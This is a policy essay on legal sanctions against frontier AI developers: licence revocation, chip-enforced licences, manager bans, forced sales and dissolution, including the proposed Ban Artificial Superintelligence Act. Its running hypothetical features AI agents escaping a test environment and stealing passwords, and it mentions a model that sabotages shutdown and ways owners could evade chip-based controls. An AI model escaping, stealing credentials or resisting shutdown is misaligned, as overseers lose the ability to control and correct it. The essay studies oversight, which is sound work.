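Developers might be better off with formal licences than with informal understandings with the government. A licence holder normally has a right to know why officials want to withdraw permission and to respond before they do. Informal understandings give companies no such right, and their customers may never learn what the government asked for.

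### How a regulator takes a licence away

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 558(c)) sets out the first steps for revoking a licence. The Act defines licences to include charters, so these steps would probably protect companies chartered under H.R. 10538 unless Congress wrote an exception.

Suppose inspectors find that a licensed developer lets hundreds of employees copy its model weights. The agency must first tell the company in writing which facts could justify revoking its licence, then give it a chance to show that it complies or to fix the problem. If the developer restricts access within a few weeks, the case normally ends.

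If the developer does nothing, the agency can start formal proceedings. Section 558(c) does not specify what kind of hearing the developer gets, so the licensing statute should. In a formal hearing, the agency usually has to prove its case, which removes much of the advantage it had when the developer was applying for the licence. The agency then issues a reasoned order to suspend or revoke the licence. The developer can appeal to a court and ask it to pause the order during the appeal.

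The agency can skip the warning and the chance to fix the problem if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Managers who deliberately hid an escape by their AI agents would therefore have no right to a second chance.

European law also allows harsh revocations if the company can go to court. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Swedish authorities acted proportionately when they revoked a restaurant's alcohol licence, although the restaurant had to close. Sweden still lost part of the case because the company could not challenge the decision in court.

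Regulators usually hold a hearing before suspending a licence, but in an emergency they can suspend first. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Notice of Emergency Decision and Order* (2025) suspended a cannabis manufacturer, Event Horizon Technologies, on 29 May 2025. An official signed the order shortly after 3 p.m., and it took effect at 5 p.m. The company could request a hearing for 5 June. The department had ten days to file formal charges, and the company could go to court at once, but the suspension would last until there was a decision on the charges or a court had reviewed the order.

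Some of the reasons in the order are much more urgent than others. The company stored large quantities of solvents, with one container visibly leaking, and used extraction equipment that no licensed engineer had certified. It also lacked an inventory plan and identification tags on some containers. The solvents could justify stopping work within two hours, but the missing tags alone surely could not. An AI regulator writing such an order should put the immediate danger first and leave paperwork breaches for the formal charges, so that a court can see why the company's hearing had to wait.

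A British case is closer to what a frontier regulator might need. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Second Supervisory Notice* (2025) concerns Equity for Growth (Securities) Limited, a small corporate finance firm. On 18 October 2024 the authority ordered the firm to stop all regulated business immediately because it appeared unable to pay its debts. The authority did not have to prove misconduct, because adequate resources are a condition of holding permission and it can act when a firm is failing, or likely to fail, to meet that condition. A frontier licence could make adequate security a condition in the same way, which would let the regulator act before anyone stole the model's weights.

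The firm could respond only after the order took effect. It sent arguments or new information four times, and on 24 January 2025, fourteen weeks after the first notice, the authority decided to keep the order in force. The firm had also lost its permissions in December 2021 and got them back in June 2022, when the authority withdrew its decision. A frontier developer that lost its permissions for six months could fall a generation of models behind, so its regulator would need to review emergency suspensions much faster.

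### What happens to models already in use

When the Financial Conduct Authority stopped the firm's business, it also made the firm tell its customers, preserve its records and stop disposing of assets, but still allowed ordinary salaries and some payments to suppliers. An order against a frontier developer could copy most of these terms. It could ban the developer from selling the weights or moving them abroad, and still let it pay the staff who guard them.

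Revoking a training licence would not by itself take existing models offline. Whether they should also be withdrawn depends on why the developer lost the licence. If the developer's managers lied about an incident but the released model is safe, customers could keep using it under outside supervision, or another licensed company could run it. If the model itself is dangerous, new management would not help, and the regulator would have to shut it down.

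ControlAI's brief does not explain what happens to application licences if the model they rely on loses its own licence. Thousands of companies might hold licences for products built on one model, and ending them all on the same day would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. The regulator could instead give them 90 days to switch models, unless the danger was too urgent. If the developer had published the model's weights, the revocation order would bind only licensed businesses.

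### Licences built into chips

A developer that has lost its licence might keep training anyway. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could block unlicensed training. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. This processor could require a valid licence before allowing certain computations, such as a training run above a set size.

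The licence would be a small file with an expiry date, signed by the regulator with a secret cryptographic key. The processor would verify the signature with the matching public key and check that the licence had not expired. The regulator would revoke the licence by not issuing the next file. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could block the chip unless its owner installed a software update about every three months, so that authorities could change the rules.

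With 90-day licences, a developer that lost the regulator's trust could keep training for an average of 45 days before its chips stopped. Weekly licences would cut this to three or four days, but then a brief outage of the regulator's computers could halt every large training run in the country. Either way, the regulator would need emergency orders for urgent dangers.

American law would also prevent a regulator from stopping the chips simply by ignoring a renewal application. Under section 558(c), if a company applies on time, its licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has made its decision. Unless Congress changed the rule for AI, the regulator would have to decide before the licence ran out or issue temporary licences.

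A determined owner could try several ways around the chips:

- Opening the case. The design would respond by wiping the chip's secret keys, and could also destroy the chip, but Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions may have weaker security.
- Using older chips. Those already in data centres lack the second processor, and would remain useful for years.
- Splitting a run into pieces, each too small to need a licence. The processors would have to communicate and count the total.
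- Stealing the regulator's key. A thief could issue licences to anyone, so the regulator might require several officials or agencies to sign each one.

Opponents of chip licensing also worry that, if the same key controlled software updates, an attacker who stole it might be able to stop large numbers of chips at once. A design that never blocked small or essential computations would limit the damage, and Petrie and colleagues include such "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible rules. These would also help make revocation more proportionate, because a hospital could keep using a model while its developer was unable to train another.

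### Three objections to licensing

Critics complain that computing power is a poor guide to danger. Belfield defends it as a proxy because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. But Belfield concedes that better algorithms and training spread across many sites would weaken the case for regulating by computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, and its developer would no longer need a licence at a threshold of 10²⁵.

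The regulator could lower the threshold, but then it would have to license many more harmless training runs. A better answer is to use computing power only to decide who must apply for a licence, and to require developers to report dangerous abilities in models of any size. That would still miss a small developer that did not test its model or kept quiet about the results.

The complaint that licences protect established companies depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. An application that cost $5 million in tests and legal fees would add more than a third to that, but less than half a percent to the roughly $1.4 billion cost of a run of 10²⁷ operations. Belfield's claim that only giant companies would face this kind of regulation assumes that the threshold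 rises over time. At ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a startup could easily need a licence, and its larger rivals would still be selling their existing models while it waited.

Licensing could keep new developers out of the market, and an earlier U.S. Senate bill states that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". Raising the threshold at which a licence is required would help most. A legal deadline for decisions and free government testing for small applicants would also help.

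The remaining objection is that no regulator would dare revoke the licence of a company on which much of the economy depends. If hospitals, banks and government departments all rely on one company's model, the company's managers can be fairly sure that officials will find a reason to wait, so the threat of revocation will not deter them.

Licensing training and release separately would partly solve this problem. The regulator could refuse a developer's next training run and leave its current models in use. Customers would lose nothing at first, but the developer could not train its next model while its rivals trained better ones. Managers would have good reason to believe the threat, because officials could carry it out without shutting down any hospital's systems.

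This would not help if the danger came from the model already in use. For that case, the regulator could require every large developer, as a condition of its licence, to keep an older model ready for essential customers and rehearse switching them to it each year. A developer that failed the rehearsal could lose permission to take on new essential customers, long before the regulator had to consider revoking its licence.

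## Removing, banning and prosecuting individuals

If a regulator cannot revoke a company's licence because too many customers depend on its service, it can act against the people who run the company instead. Customers keep the service, and the penalty falls on the managers who made the bad decision. The state could bar them from the industry, fine them, prosecute them or order the company to dismiss them.

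These measures vary widely in severity. Someone removed under a dismissal order can start at a rival the next week. An industry ban prevents that, so it is more effective but also much harsher. A personal fine works only if the company cannot reimburse it. Prosecution can end in prison, but prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually takes years.

The EU's AI Act and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois fine companies, not their managers. Banking law has all four measures, and regulators have used them long enough to show how they work.

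### How American regulators remove bankers

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), a federal banking agency can remove a bank's directors, officers or employees and bar them from the whole industry. It must establish three things:

- **Misconduct.** The person broke a law or a formal order, took part in an unsafe banking practice, or breached a duty of loyalty or care to the bank.
- **Effect.** As a result, the bank lost money or probably will, depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained from it.
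- **Culpability.** The person was dishonest, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

The culpability condition protects bankers who simply made a bad loan. The effect condition can also be hard to meet. In 2013 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began proceedings against Harry Calcutt, who ran a small bank in Michigan, over loans to a group of property companies, and it ordered his removal in 2020. In 2023 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the agency had used the wrong legal test for whether his conduct caused the harm. Ten years is a long time in frontier AI, so a regulator would need a way to suspend managers while their cases continued.

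Banking agencies can suspend a banker at once if the bank or its depositors need protection, and the banker then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension. A separate rule covers bankers charged with serious crimes of dishonesty, and the Supreme Court considered it in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC had suspended James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, after a grand jury indicted him for fraud and false statements. He objected that he had received no hearing before the suspension and might wait up to 90 days for a decision afterwards.

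The justices unanimously upheld the suspension. They accepted that Mallen had a constitutional interest in keeping his job, but thought the government could hold the hearing after suspending him because it had to act quickly and the indictment gave some assurance that the charges were not baseless. An AI regulator acting on its own suspicions would not have an indictment, so it should offer a hearing much sooner than 90 days.

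The three main federal banking agencies issue dozens of removal and prohibition orders in a typical year. Many are against tellers or loan officers who stole money, most of whom consent. Orders against senior bankers are rarer. The best-known case is that of John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban and paid $17.5 million. He had already left the bank, so the ban protected the public mainly as a warning to other executives.

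Anyone who defies a ban commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

American agencies have to find out who was responsible after something has gone wrong, whereas since 2016 British banks have had to assign responsibility in advance. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of responsibilities, so a bank cannot easily claim that nobody was responsible for a failure.

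The statement matters because of the "duty of responsibility". If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the senior manager in charge of that activity if the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The manager need not have been dishonest or even known about the breach. Parliament originally meant to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it changed the law in May 2016, two months after the regime began, so regulators have to prove that the managers did not.

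Making named executives responsible for specific duties could work well in an AI company. One could be responsible for the security of model weights, another for testing and a third for reporting incidents. If agents escaped from a test environment and nobody told the regulator, investigators would know whom to question first.

British regulators have rarely punished senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The next fine seems to have come only in 2023, when they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. Regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million. The cases against both men relied on the regime's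 conduct rules, and the duty of responsibility has hardly been tested.

The small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find cases hard to prove. In a 2020 survey by one of the regulators, about 95 percent of the firms that responded said the regime had improved behaviour, though firms may hesitate to tell their own regulator otherwise.

Britain also has a criminal offence for senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew of the risk and that his or her conduct fell "far below" what anyone could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years, but nobody appears to have faced the charge.

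### Prison and industry bans in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill is much harsher. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that the country could not let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules, but the bill's penalties reach well beyond chief executives. Its ban on systems with precursor traits, which according to Reason include the ability to hack into computers, also applies to possession and funding. It could therefore cover an engineer who trains such a system, an outside researcher who keeps a copy to study it, and an investor who pays for the chips.

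The prison term of up to 20 years applies to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who had no idea that a model could hack into computers would not be guilty, but one who had seen worrying test results and carried on might be. The bill also punishes attempts, but courts usually require intent for those, so recklessness would matter mainly when someone had built a forbidden system.

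This could put developers that talk openly about danger at a disadvantage. Roll Call quotes Sanders arguing that it is irresponsible to let company leaders move forward "if the leaders acknowledge they are losing control". A prosecutor could use the same acknowledgement as proof that a chief executive knew the risk. A rival who never commissioned a safety test or mentioned the risk would be harder to convict. Congress could reduce this problem by making it an offence to skip required tests, so that ignorance would not be a defence.

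According to Wilkins, the bill also includes 10-year industry bans for individual employees. He describes the bans as a penalty for "rogue actors" that do not comply with the new department's charter, and the prison sentences as one for the worst offenders. He does not specify which breaches would lead to a ban, or whether an employee would have to know about them. A ban should require at least dishonesty or wilful disregard, as it does in banking law, because an ordinary employee may have no say in whether the company complies.

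A ten-year ban is close to permanent in this field. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so an engineer banned in 2016 would have returned to an almost unrecognisable industry.

Lithuania barred former KGB officers for 10 years from government posts and from many private jobs, including in banking and communications. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the private-sector ban was disproportionate, partly because the law did not define the forbidden jobs precisely and came years after the two applicants had left the KGB. A ban on working in "the AI industry" could be similarly imprecise, since hospitals, banks and carmakers all employ people to work on AI. A narrower ban, for instance on managing large training runs, would be easier to justify and would still protect the public.

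### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar are only partly right to compare their bill's 20-year maximum sentence with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272), anyone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. The bill's maximum is lower than the minimum for this offence, which seems to be the one the sponsors have in mind. But 18 U.S.C. 832 does set a 20-year maximum for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state that sponsors terrorism.

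The larger difference is that prosecutors must prove knowledge for the nuclear offence, and a warhead can't be built by accident. A developer can easily train a model that turns out to deceive people, which is another of the bill's precursor traits, and may discover this only afterwards. The nuclear comparison works better for someone who set out to build superintelligence after Congress had banned it. For precursor traits, which many current models have, 20 years looks disproportionate unless the person defied an order to stop.

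### Dismissing whole teams

*A Narrow Path* would let regulators fire entire teams. The main difficulty is that hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits several hundred contributors, including people who cleaned data, fixed software or measured how often the model gave harmful answers. Only a few of them could have decided to stop the training run.

Safety staff might lose their jobs along with everyone else. They are often part of the team that trains the model because they need access to it, and they know its faults better than any outsider. A company that had to keep the model secure after dismissing them would be relying on people who had never worked with it.

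Mass dismissals can fail to address the cause of a problem. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for opening unauthorised accounts, but the abuses continued because managers kept the sales targets that had encouraged them.

Dismissed engineers would also find new jobs quickly. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days. If a regulator dismissed a team, a competitor might hire all of its members, who would already know how to build the dangerous system.

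An industry ban would stop engineers from joining a competitor at home but not necessarily abroad. The United States has some power over its citizens in other countries, and in 2022 it restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. But many of the engineers at frontier developers are not American, and a government cannot easily stop them from going home. Some would probably take their expertise to a country with weaker rules.

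Fear of dismissal could also make everyone less safe. If one person's report can lead to 200 colleagues losing their jobs, that person has a strong reason to stay quiet, and the colleagues have a strong reason to insist on it. American aviation instead encourages reporting. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA will normally escape any penalty, and investigators learn about problems they would otherwise have missed.

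Dismissing a small team that knowingly carried on with a forbidden project is easier to justify. Breaking up the team would slow the project, because some of what its members know is not written down. But the regulator could establish what each member of a small team did, so it would not need to punish them collectively. It could also order the company to close the project and move the staff to other work, which would keep them from joining rivals.

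### Why company fines may not be enough

Despite these problems, supporters of personal liability can point out that shareholders, rather than executives, pay a company's fines. The fines sometimes come years later, when the people responsible have collected their bonuses and left.

A personal fine can also be far smaller than a company's and still deter. In the earlier example, where the developer had an even chance of being caught, the company's fine had to exceed $200 million. If the manager who decided to hide the incident would earn a $2 million bonus for finishing the model on time, a personal fine above $4 million would make the manager expect to lose money by hiding it. The law would have to stop the company from paying the manager's fine, as American rules already do for bankers.

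This works less well for founders. A founder who owns 5 percent of a developer worth $200 billion has a $10 billion stake, and gains $100 million if hiding the incident raises the company's value by 1 percent. A fine large enough to deter a founder would be enormous, and a court might well reduce it. Losing control of the company or going to prison is a more credible threat to someone that rich.

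Prosecutors can still choose the wrong person. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers, and Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, concealed the theft from federal investigators. He paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and hiding a crime, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, although Sullivan had told him about the breach. Many security officers concluded that they would take the blame for their superiors' decisions. Named responsibilities like those in British banks would help, if the chief executive also has some.

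### Who should pay for the concealed escape

Suppose that, in the running example, the chief executive and the head of research decided to hide the agents' escape and the theft of passwords. The training team has 200 members, 15 of whom work on safety. Those 15 discovered the escape and told the head of research. A month later, one of them went to the regulator.

Removing the two executives would probably be proportionate, because they broke the reporting law and did so dishonestly. Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed, but a test like the one for banks would require only that the public could have been. The regulator could suspend both executives immediately, based on the employee's report and the company's own records, and hold a hearing within about ten days. The executives might be able to show that the company's lawyers had told them the incident did not need reporting,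 which would weaken the case that they acted dishonestly.

A ban of three to five years from running a frontier developer would be easier to defend than a ten-year ban from the whole industry. The regulator could add personal fines based on what each executive stood to gain. Prosecution should depend on what the executives did once the regulator started asking questions. If they destroyed records or lied to investigators, existing laws on obstruction and false statements would apply, and the case would resemble Sullivan's.

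Dismissing all 200 people would fail the necessity test, since removing two of them deals with the concealment. It would also punish the employee who exposed it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could treat that employee even worse. Once the safety staff discovered the escape, they knew the model could hack into computers. Anyone on the team who kept working on it for the next month was arguably developing a forbidden system recklessly, and so was the employee who waited that long to report it. A sensible prosecutor would not bring that case, but an employee deciding whether to call the regulator cannot be sure of that. Congress should therefore protect people who report a danger, even if they helped to create it or waited too long.

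Removing the two executives would also weaken the case for harsher measures against the company. The regulator had argued for a 30-day halt because it could not trust safeguards run by managers who had just deceived it. With new managers and outside inspectors in place, the regulator would need to show that the model itself was still dangerous.

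## Forced asset sales and dissolution

New managers may change little if the owner who chose the old ones still controls the company. A founder who holds most of the votes can replace dismissed executives with others who think the same way. The state could then make the owner sell, or it could dissolve the company.

A forced sale transfers the business to a new owner and leaves the old owner with the proceeds, while dissolution ends the business and its assets must be sold, distributed or destroyed. The EU's AI Act authorises neither. Competition and national security law already allow forced sales, so their mechanics are fairly well understood.

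### How a forced sale works

Most of the European Commission's experience with asset sales comes from merger cases, in which companies agree to sell a business to get their merger approved. An order forcing an unwilling owner to sell would need the same elements as those agreements.

The order first defines what the company must sell. The business being sold has to be able to operate on its own, so the sale normally includes staff, contracts and licences as well as equipment. Until the sale, a trustee makes sure the seller doesn't neglect the business or move its best engineers elsewhere. The trustee is often an accounting firm that the seller pays and the Commission approves.

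The seller usually has about six months to find a buyer. The Commission must approve the buyer, who has to be independent of the seller, have the money and expertise to run the business, and raise no new competition problem. If the seller doesn't find a buyer in time, a trustee gets about three more months to sell the business at whatever price it can obtain, which gives the seller a good reason to find a buyer itself.

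If no suitable buyer bids, the authority can allow more time, add more valuable assets (which competition lawyers call "crown jewels") to the package, or close the business. A statute on AI should specify in advance which of these the authority will do, though bidders who know that the alternative is closure may offer very little.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, allows forced sales only for repeated breaches. Under Article 18, the Commission can investigate a platform for "systematic non-compliance", which the law presumes after three decisions against the same company within eight years. If the company has also maintained or strengthened its market position, the Commission can impose any remedy that is proportionate and necessary, including a sale of part of the business. Before that, it can fine the company up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover,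 or 20 percent for a repeated breach.

This is a proper enforcement pyramid, but it is slow. The first two decisions under the Act, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, each took 13 months, and an Article 18 investigation can take another year. That pace may suit a search engine that has dominated its market for two decades, but a frontier developer could train several generations of models before the Commission could impose the strongest sanctions. The Act also covers only listed services, which do not include general-purpose AI models.

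### The forced sale of TikTok

A 2024 American law gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's US business. To enforce the deadline, the law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of $5,000 per user if they kept supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025, unless the president had approved a sale. The new owner had to be free of Chinese control and could not cooperate with ByteDance on the algorithm that chooses videos.

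The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court found that keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users was important enough. TikTok proposed milder measures, including a security agreement it had negotiated with the government, but the Court held that Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive option.

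A European court would have examined that agreement more closely. The government argued that it could not check whether TikTok complied. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle, which would have inspected it, expected a full review to take three years. Model weights are even harder to inspect, so an AI regulator could make a similar argument against relying on a developer's promises.

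TikTok also complained that Congress had singled it out, a complaint similar to Bank Mellat's. The Court accepted that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified special treatment, and warned that a law aimed at anyone else would need its own analysis.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. TikTok had shut down in the United States for part of a day, after which President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly postponed the deadline. Congress had allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, for a sale already well advanced. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took 15 percent each, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20.

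ByteDance also kept the algorithm and licensed it to the new company, which retrains it on American data. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on cooperation, and the algorithm was one of Congress's main concerns. China had required permits for exporting such algorithms since 2020, so Beijing could have blocked a sale that included it. Washington could similarly block the sale of an American developer's weights if Europe ordered one.

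### What an AI developer could sell

Chips and data centres are the easiest assets to sell, because many companies want them and the seller no longer has them after the sale. But frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so often there is only a lease to transfer. The most likely buyers are cloud companies and rival developers. Moving 100,000 chips from a careless developer to a careful one would improve safety, but it would not reduce the world's capacity to train dangerous models.

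Training data is harder to transfer. A publisher that licensed its archive to one developer may have forbidden any transfer, and privacy law limits the sale of users' conversations. The choice of buyer also matters. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, its co-founder and former chief executive, bought its data on about 15 million customers for $305 million. The sale was lawful, but a similar purchase would defeat an order meant to remove an owner.

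Customer contracts lose value quickly if customers can cancel when the provider is sold. Staff can also leave, and California, where many of them live, does not enforce clauses that forbid them to join a competitor. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers of Windsurf, which made programming tools, and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to its technology. A few days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. A forced sale could unintentionally leave the buyer without the developer's best researchers in the same way, if they resigned as soon as they heard of the order.

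The weights are usually the most valuable thing a developer owns. Selling them, unlike selling a factory, leaves the seller with every copy it fails to delete. There may be dozens, including checkpoints, backups and versions on cloud companies' servers. The trustee can search storage systems, read access logs and make managers sign sworn statements, but cannot prove that no copy remains. A hidden mark in the model might expose a seller that offered a copy to the public, but it would be little use against one that ran the copy only for its own research.

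The developer may also have trained other models on the outputs of the one it is selling. An order that covers only the named model would then leave the developer with much of the same ability, so the trustee would need to know how its other models were built.

Even the bidding creates a risk of theft. Nobody will pay billions of dollars for a model without testing it first, and if five bidders each get a copy of the weights, thieves have five more places to steal them from. The trustee should make bidders run their tests on the seller's servers and give the weights only to the winner.

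### When deletion is better than a sale

A sale changes who owns something, so it removes only the dangers that come from the owner. Congress thought TikTok was dangerous because of who controlled it, so a sale was a sensible remedy. A sale could also help when an AI developer has very poor security, because a more careful company could run the same model with less risk of theft.

If the danger is in the weights, selling the model transfers the danger to the buyer. A model that sabotages attempts to shut it down will also do so on the buyer's servers. The buyer may even be less able to control it, since the people who trained the model and know its faults may have gone elsewhere.

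An ordinary auction would tend to favor buyers who plan to spend less on security and testing. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $3 billion from a model. One would spend $1 billion on security and testing, so it can bid up to $2 billion. The other would spend $200 million, so it can bid up to $2.8 billion. A trustee who has to get the best price must sell to the second company. *A Narrow Path* proposes auctioning the assets of dissolved developers, which would be a mistake for model weights unless the regulator first excluded careless bidders.

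A regulator that orders the sale of a frontier model could easily find no suitable buyer. The companies best able to run the model safely are other frontier developers, and a competition authority would be reluctant to let one of them absorb a major rival. A startup would raise no competition concern but might have nowhere secure to keep the weights.

Deleting a model serves safety better than selling it when no available buyer could operate it safely. The deletion order should cover checkpoints and any models trained to imitate the original, and it could let investigators keep one sealed copy until they finish their work. A hidden copy would undermine either remedy, but it would be easier to recognise as illegal after a deletion order, because nobody would be allowed to run the model, than after a sale, when it could be mistaken for the buyer's copy.

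Deleting a model costs its owner far more than a forced sale, because the owner receives no payment. Regulators that have ordered deletion, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, have mostly dealt with small models. Before ordering the deletion of a frontier model, a regulator should have test results indicating that the problem lies in the weights themselves, and should be able to explain why a new owner or further training would not solve it.

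### Whether a sale is a remedy or a punishment

An owner forced to sell a business is paid for it, so in principle the owner loses control but no money. American courts have taken roughly this view. Before the Supreme Court heard TikTok's case, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that Congress had unconstitutionally punished a named company, because the law aimed at future risks and ByteDance could keep TikTok available by selling it.

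Some owners even profit from a forced sale. In 2019 American officials made Kunlun, a Chinese company, agree to sell the dating app Grindr because they feared what China could learn from its users' data. Kunlun had paid about $245 million for Grindr and sold it in 2020 for about $600 million.

A seller with a deadline is in a weak position. If a business worth $20 billion sells for $14 billion because buyers know it must be sold within months, the owner loses $6 billion. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 20 times the maximum fine under the AI Act. The buyer gains this money rather than the public, which makes it an odd penalty, but a court weighing burden against benefit should still count it. Vice President JD Vance valued TikTok's American business at about $14 billion, much less than many analysts had estimated.

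European competition law has a version of the necessity step for forced sales. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may order a structural change, such as a sale, only if no rule about the company's behaviour would work equally well, or if any equally effective rule would burden the company more than the structural change would. The second condition matters because a company might reasonably prefer to sell a division once rather than have inspectors in it for ten years.

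American judges can be just as cautious. The federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, and the government asked him to make the company sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, finding that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints and that the government had overreached. He instead ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. An AI regulator that wants to force a sale should show how the asset contributed to the breach.

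A forced sale would at first fail the necessity step for the developer that hid its agents' escape, because the regulator could instead remove the two executives responsible. If a founder with 60 percent of the votes then appointed two replacements, and they concealed another escape on the founder's instructions, the problem would be the founder's control. Selling the weights or the data centres would be a poor way to address that.

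The regulator could instead ask a court to give the founder's voting rights to an independent trustee. The founder would keep the shares and any profit from them, and the company would keep its staff and customers. If the founder went on giving orders informally, the regulator could require the founder to sell the shares. Either measure would be easier to defend than breaking up the company's assets, and the model weights could stay where they are.

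### Who can dissolve a company

American companies usually get their charters from a state, and large ones most often choose Delaware. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Judges have generally looked for sustained fraud or lawbreaking, so a single concealed incident would probably not be enough. In Britain, a minister can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest.

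Federal law has no general equivalent for companies that commit crimes. The closest is a sentencing guideline that calls for a fine high enough to take all of an organisation's net assets, but it applies only to organisations that operate primarily for a criminal purpose, and no frontier developer comes close to that description.

Some lawmakers want to make corporate charters easier for states to withdraw. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill that is not about AI, describes a corporation's existence and privileges as "conditional grants of legal status" rather than natural rights. That is a fair account of where charters come from, but it doesn't settle when a state should withdraw one, because lenders, employees and customers have also relied on the charter.

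In 2022, New York judge Joel Cohen threw out the part of a case in which the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sought to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its leaders' alleged misuse of money. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the association's own members and donors, and that James could address it through narrower claims against the people responsible. This reasoning is very close to the necessity step of a proportionality test, though American law may lack a general test of that kind.

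Delaware law keeps a dissolved company in existence for at least three years so that it can settle lawsuits, collect debts and sell property. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, then other creditors, and shareholders take what remains. Suppose winding up a developer raises $9 billion. Lenders with a claim on its chips are owed $6 billion, and suppliers, customers who paid in advance and other creditors are owed $4 billion. The second group would share the remaining $3 billion, or 75 cents for each dollar owed, and shareholders would get nothing.

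Anyone the company's models had injured would normally be in that second group. Dissolution could therefore leave victims with less than they would get if the company stayed in business and paid them out of future profits.

Employees would lose their jobs and any shares they held, though the engineers would soon find other work. Customers would lose the service unless another company took it over. A court could reduce the harm by letting a trustee keep essential services running for several months, if the model was safe enough to use.

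### The "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill in early September. Its harshest sanction is a "corporate death penalty," but Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office did not explain how the penalty would work or whether anyone would liquidate a company's assets.

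The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced three weeks later seems to be more specific. The blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the maximum sanction for a company is "judicial dissolution", in which a court orders the business to shut down. A personal blog post is weak evidence for the contents of a federal bill, but a court order is the obvious way to force a company to close.

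If dissolution is only a maximum, a judge could choose a milder penalty for a less serious breach. The summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, sounds stricter because it states that entities "shall be subject to" the penalty, including for attempts to get around the pause. Mandatory dissolution would be far harder to defend, because the court could not consider whether a fine or a halt would have been enough.

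It is also unclear which charter a company would lose. Revoking the charter issued by the new federal department would stop Google from developing advanced AI but leave it free to sell advertising. Dissolving Google under a court order would also end its search engine, email service and maps, which have little to do with superintelligence. For a large company with many businesses, revoking the federal charter would nearly always be more proportionate.

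A dissolved developer's models would be difficult to sell because the bill forbids anyone to possess a system with a precursor trait. Anyone who bought such a model from a trustee would be committing a crime. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and destruction fits their aim much better than an auction. They would still need a rule for models that have a precursor trait but fall short of superintelligence, which may include most of what frontier developers now own.

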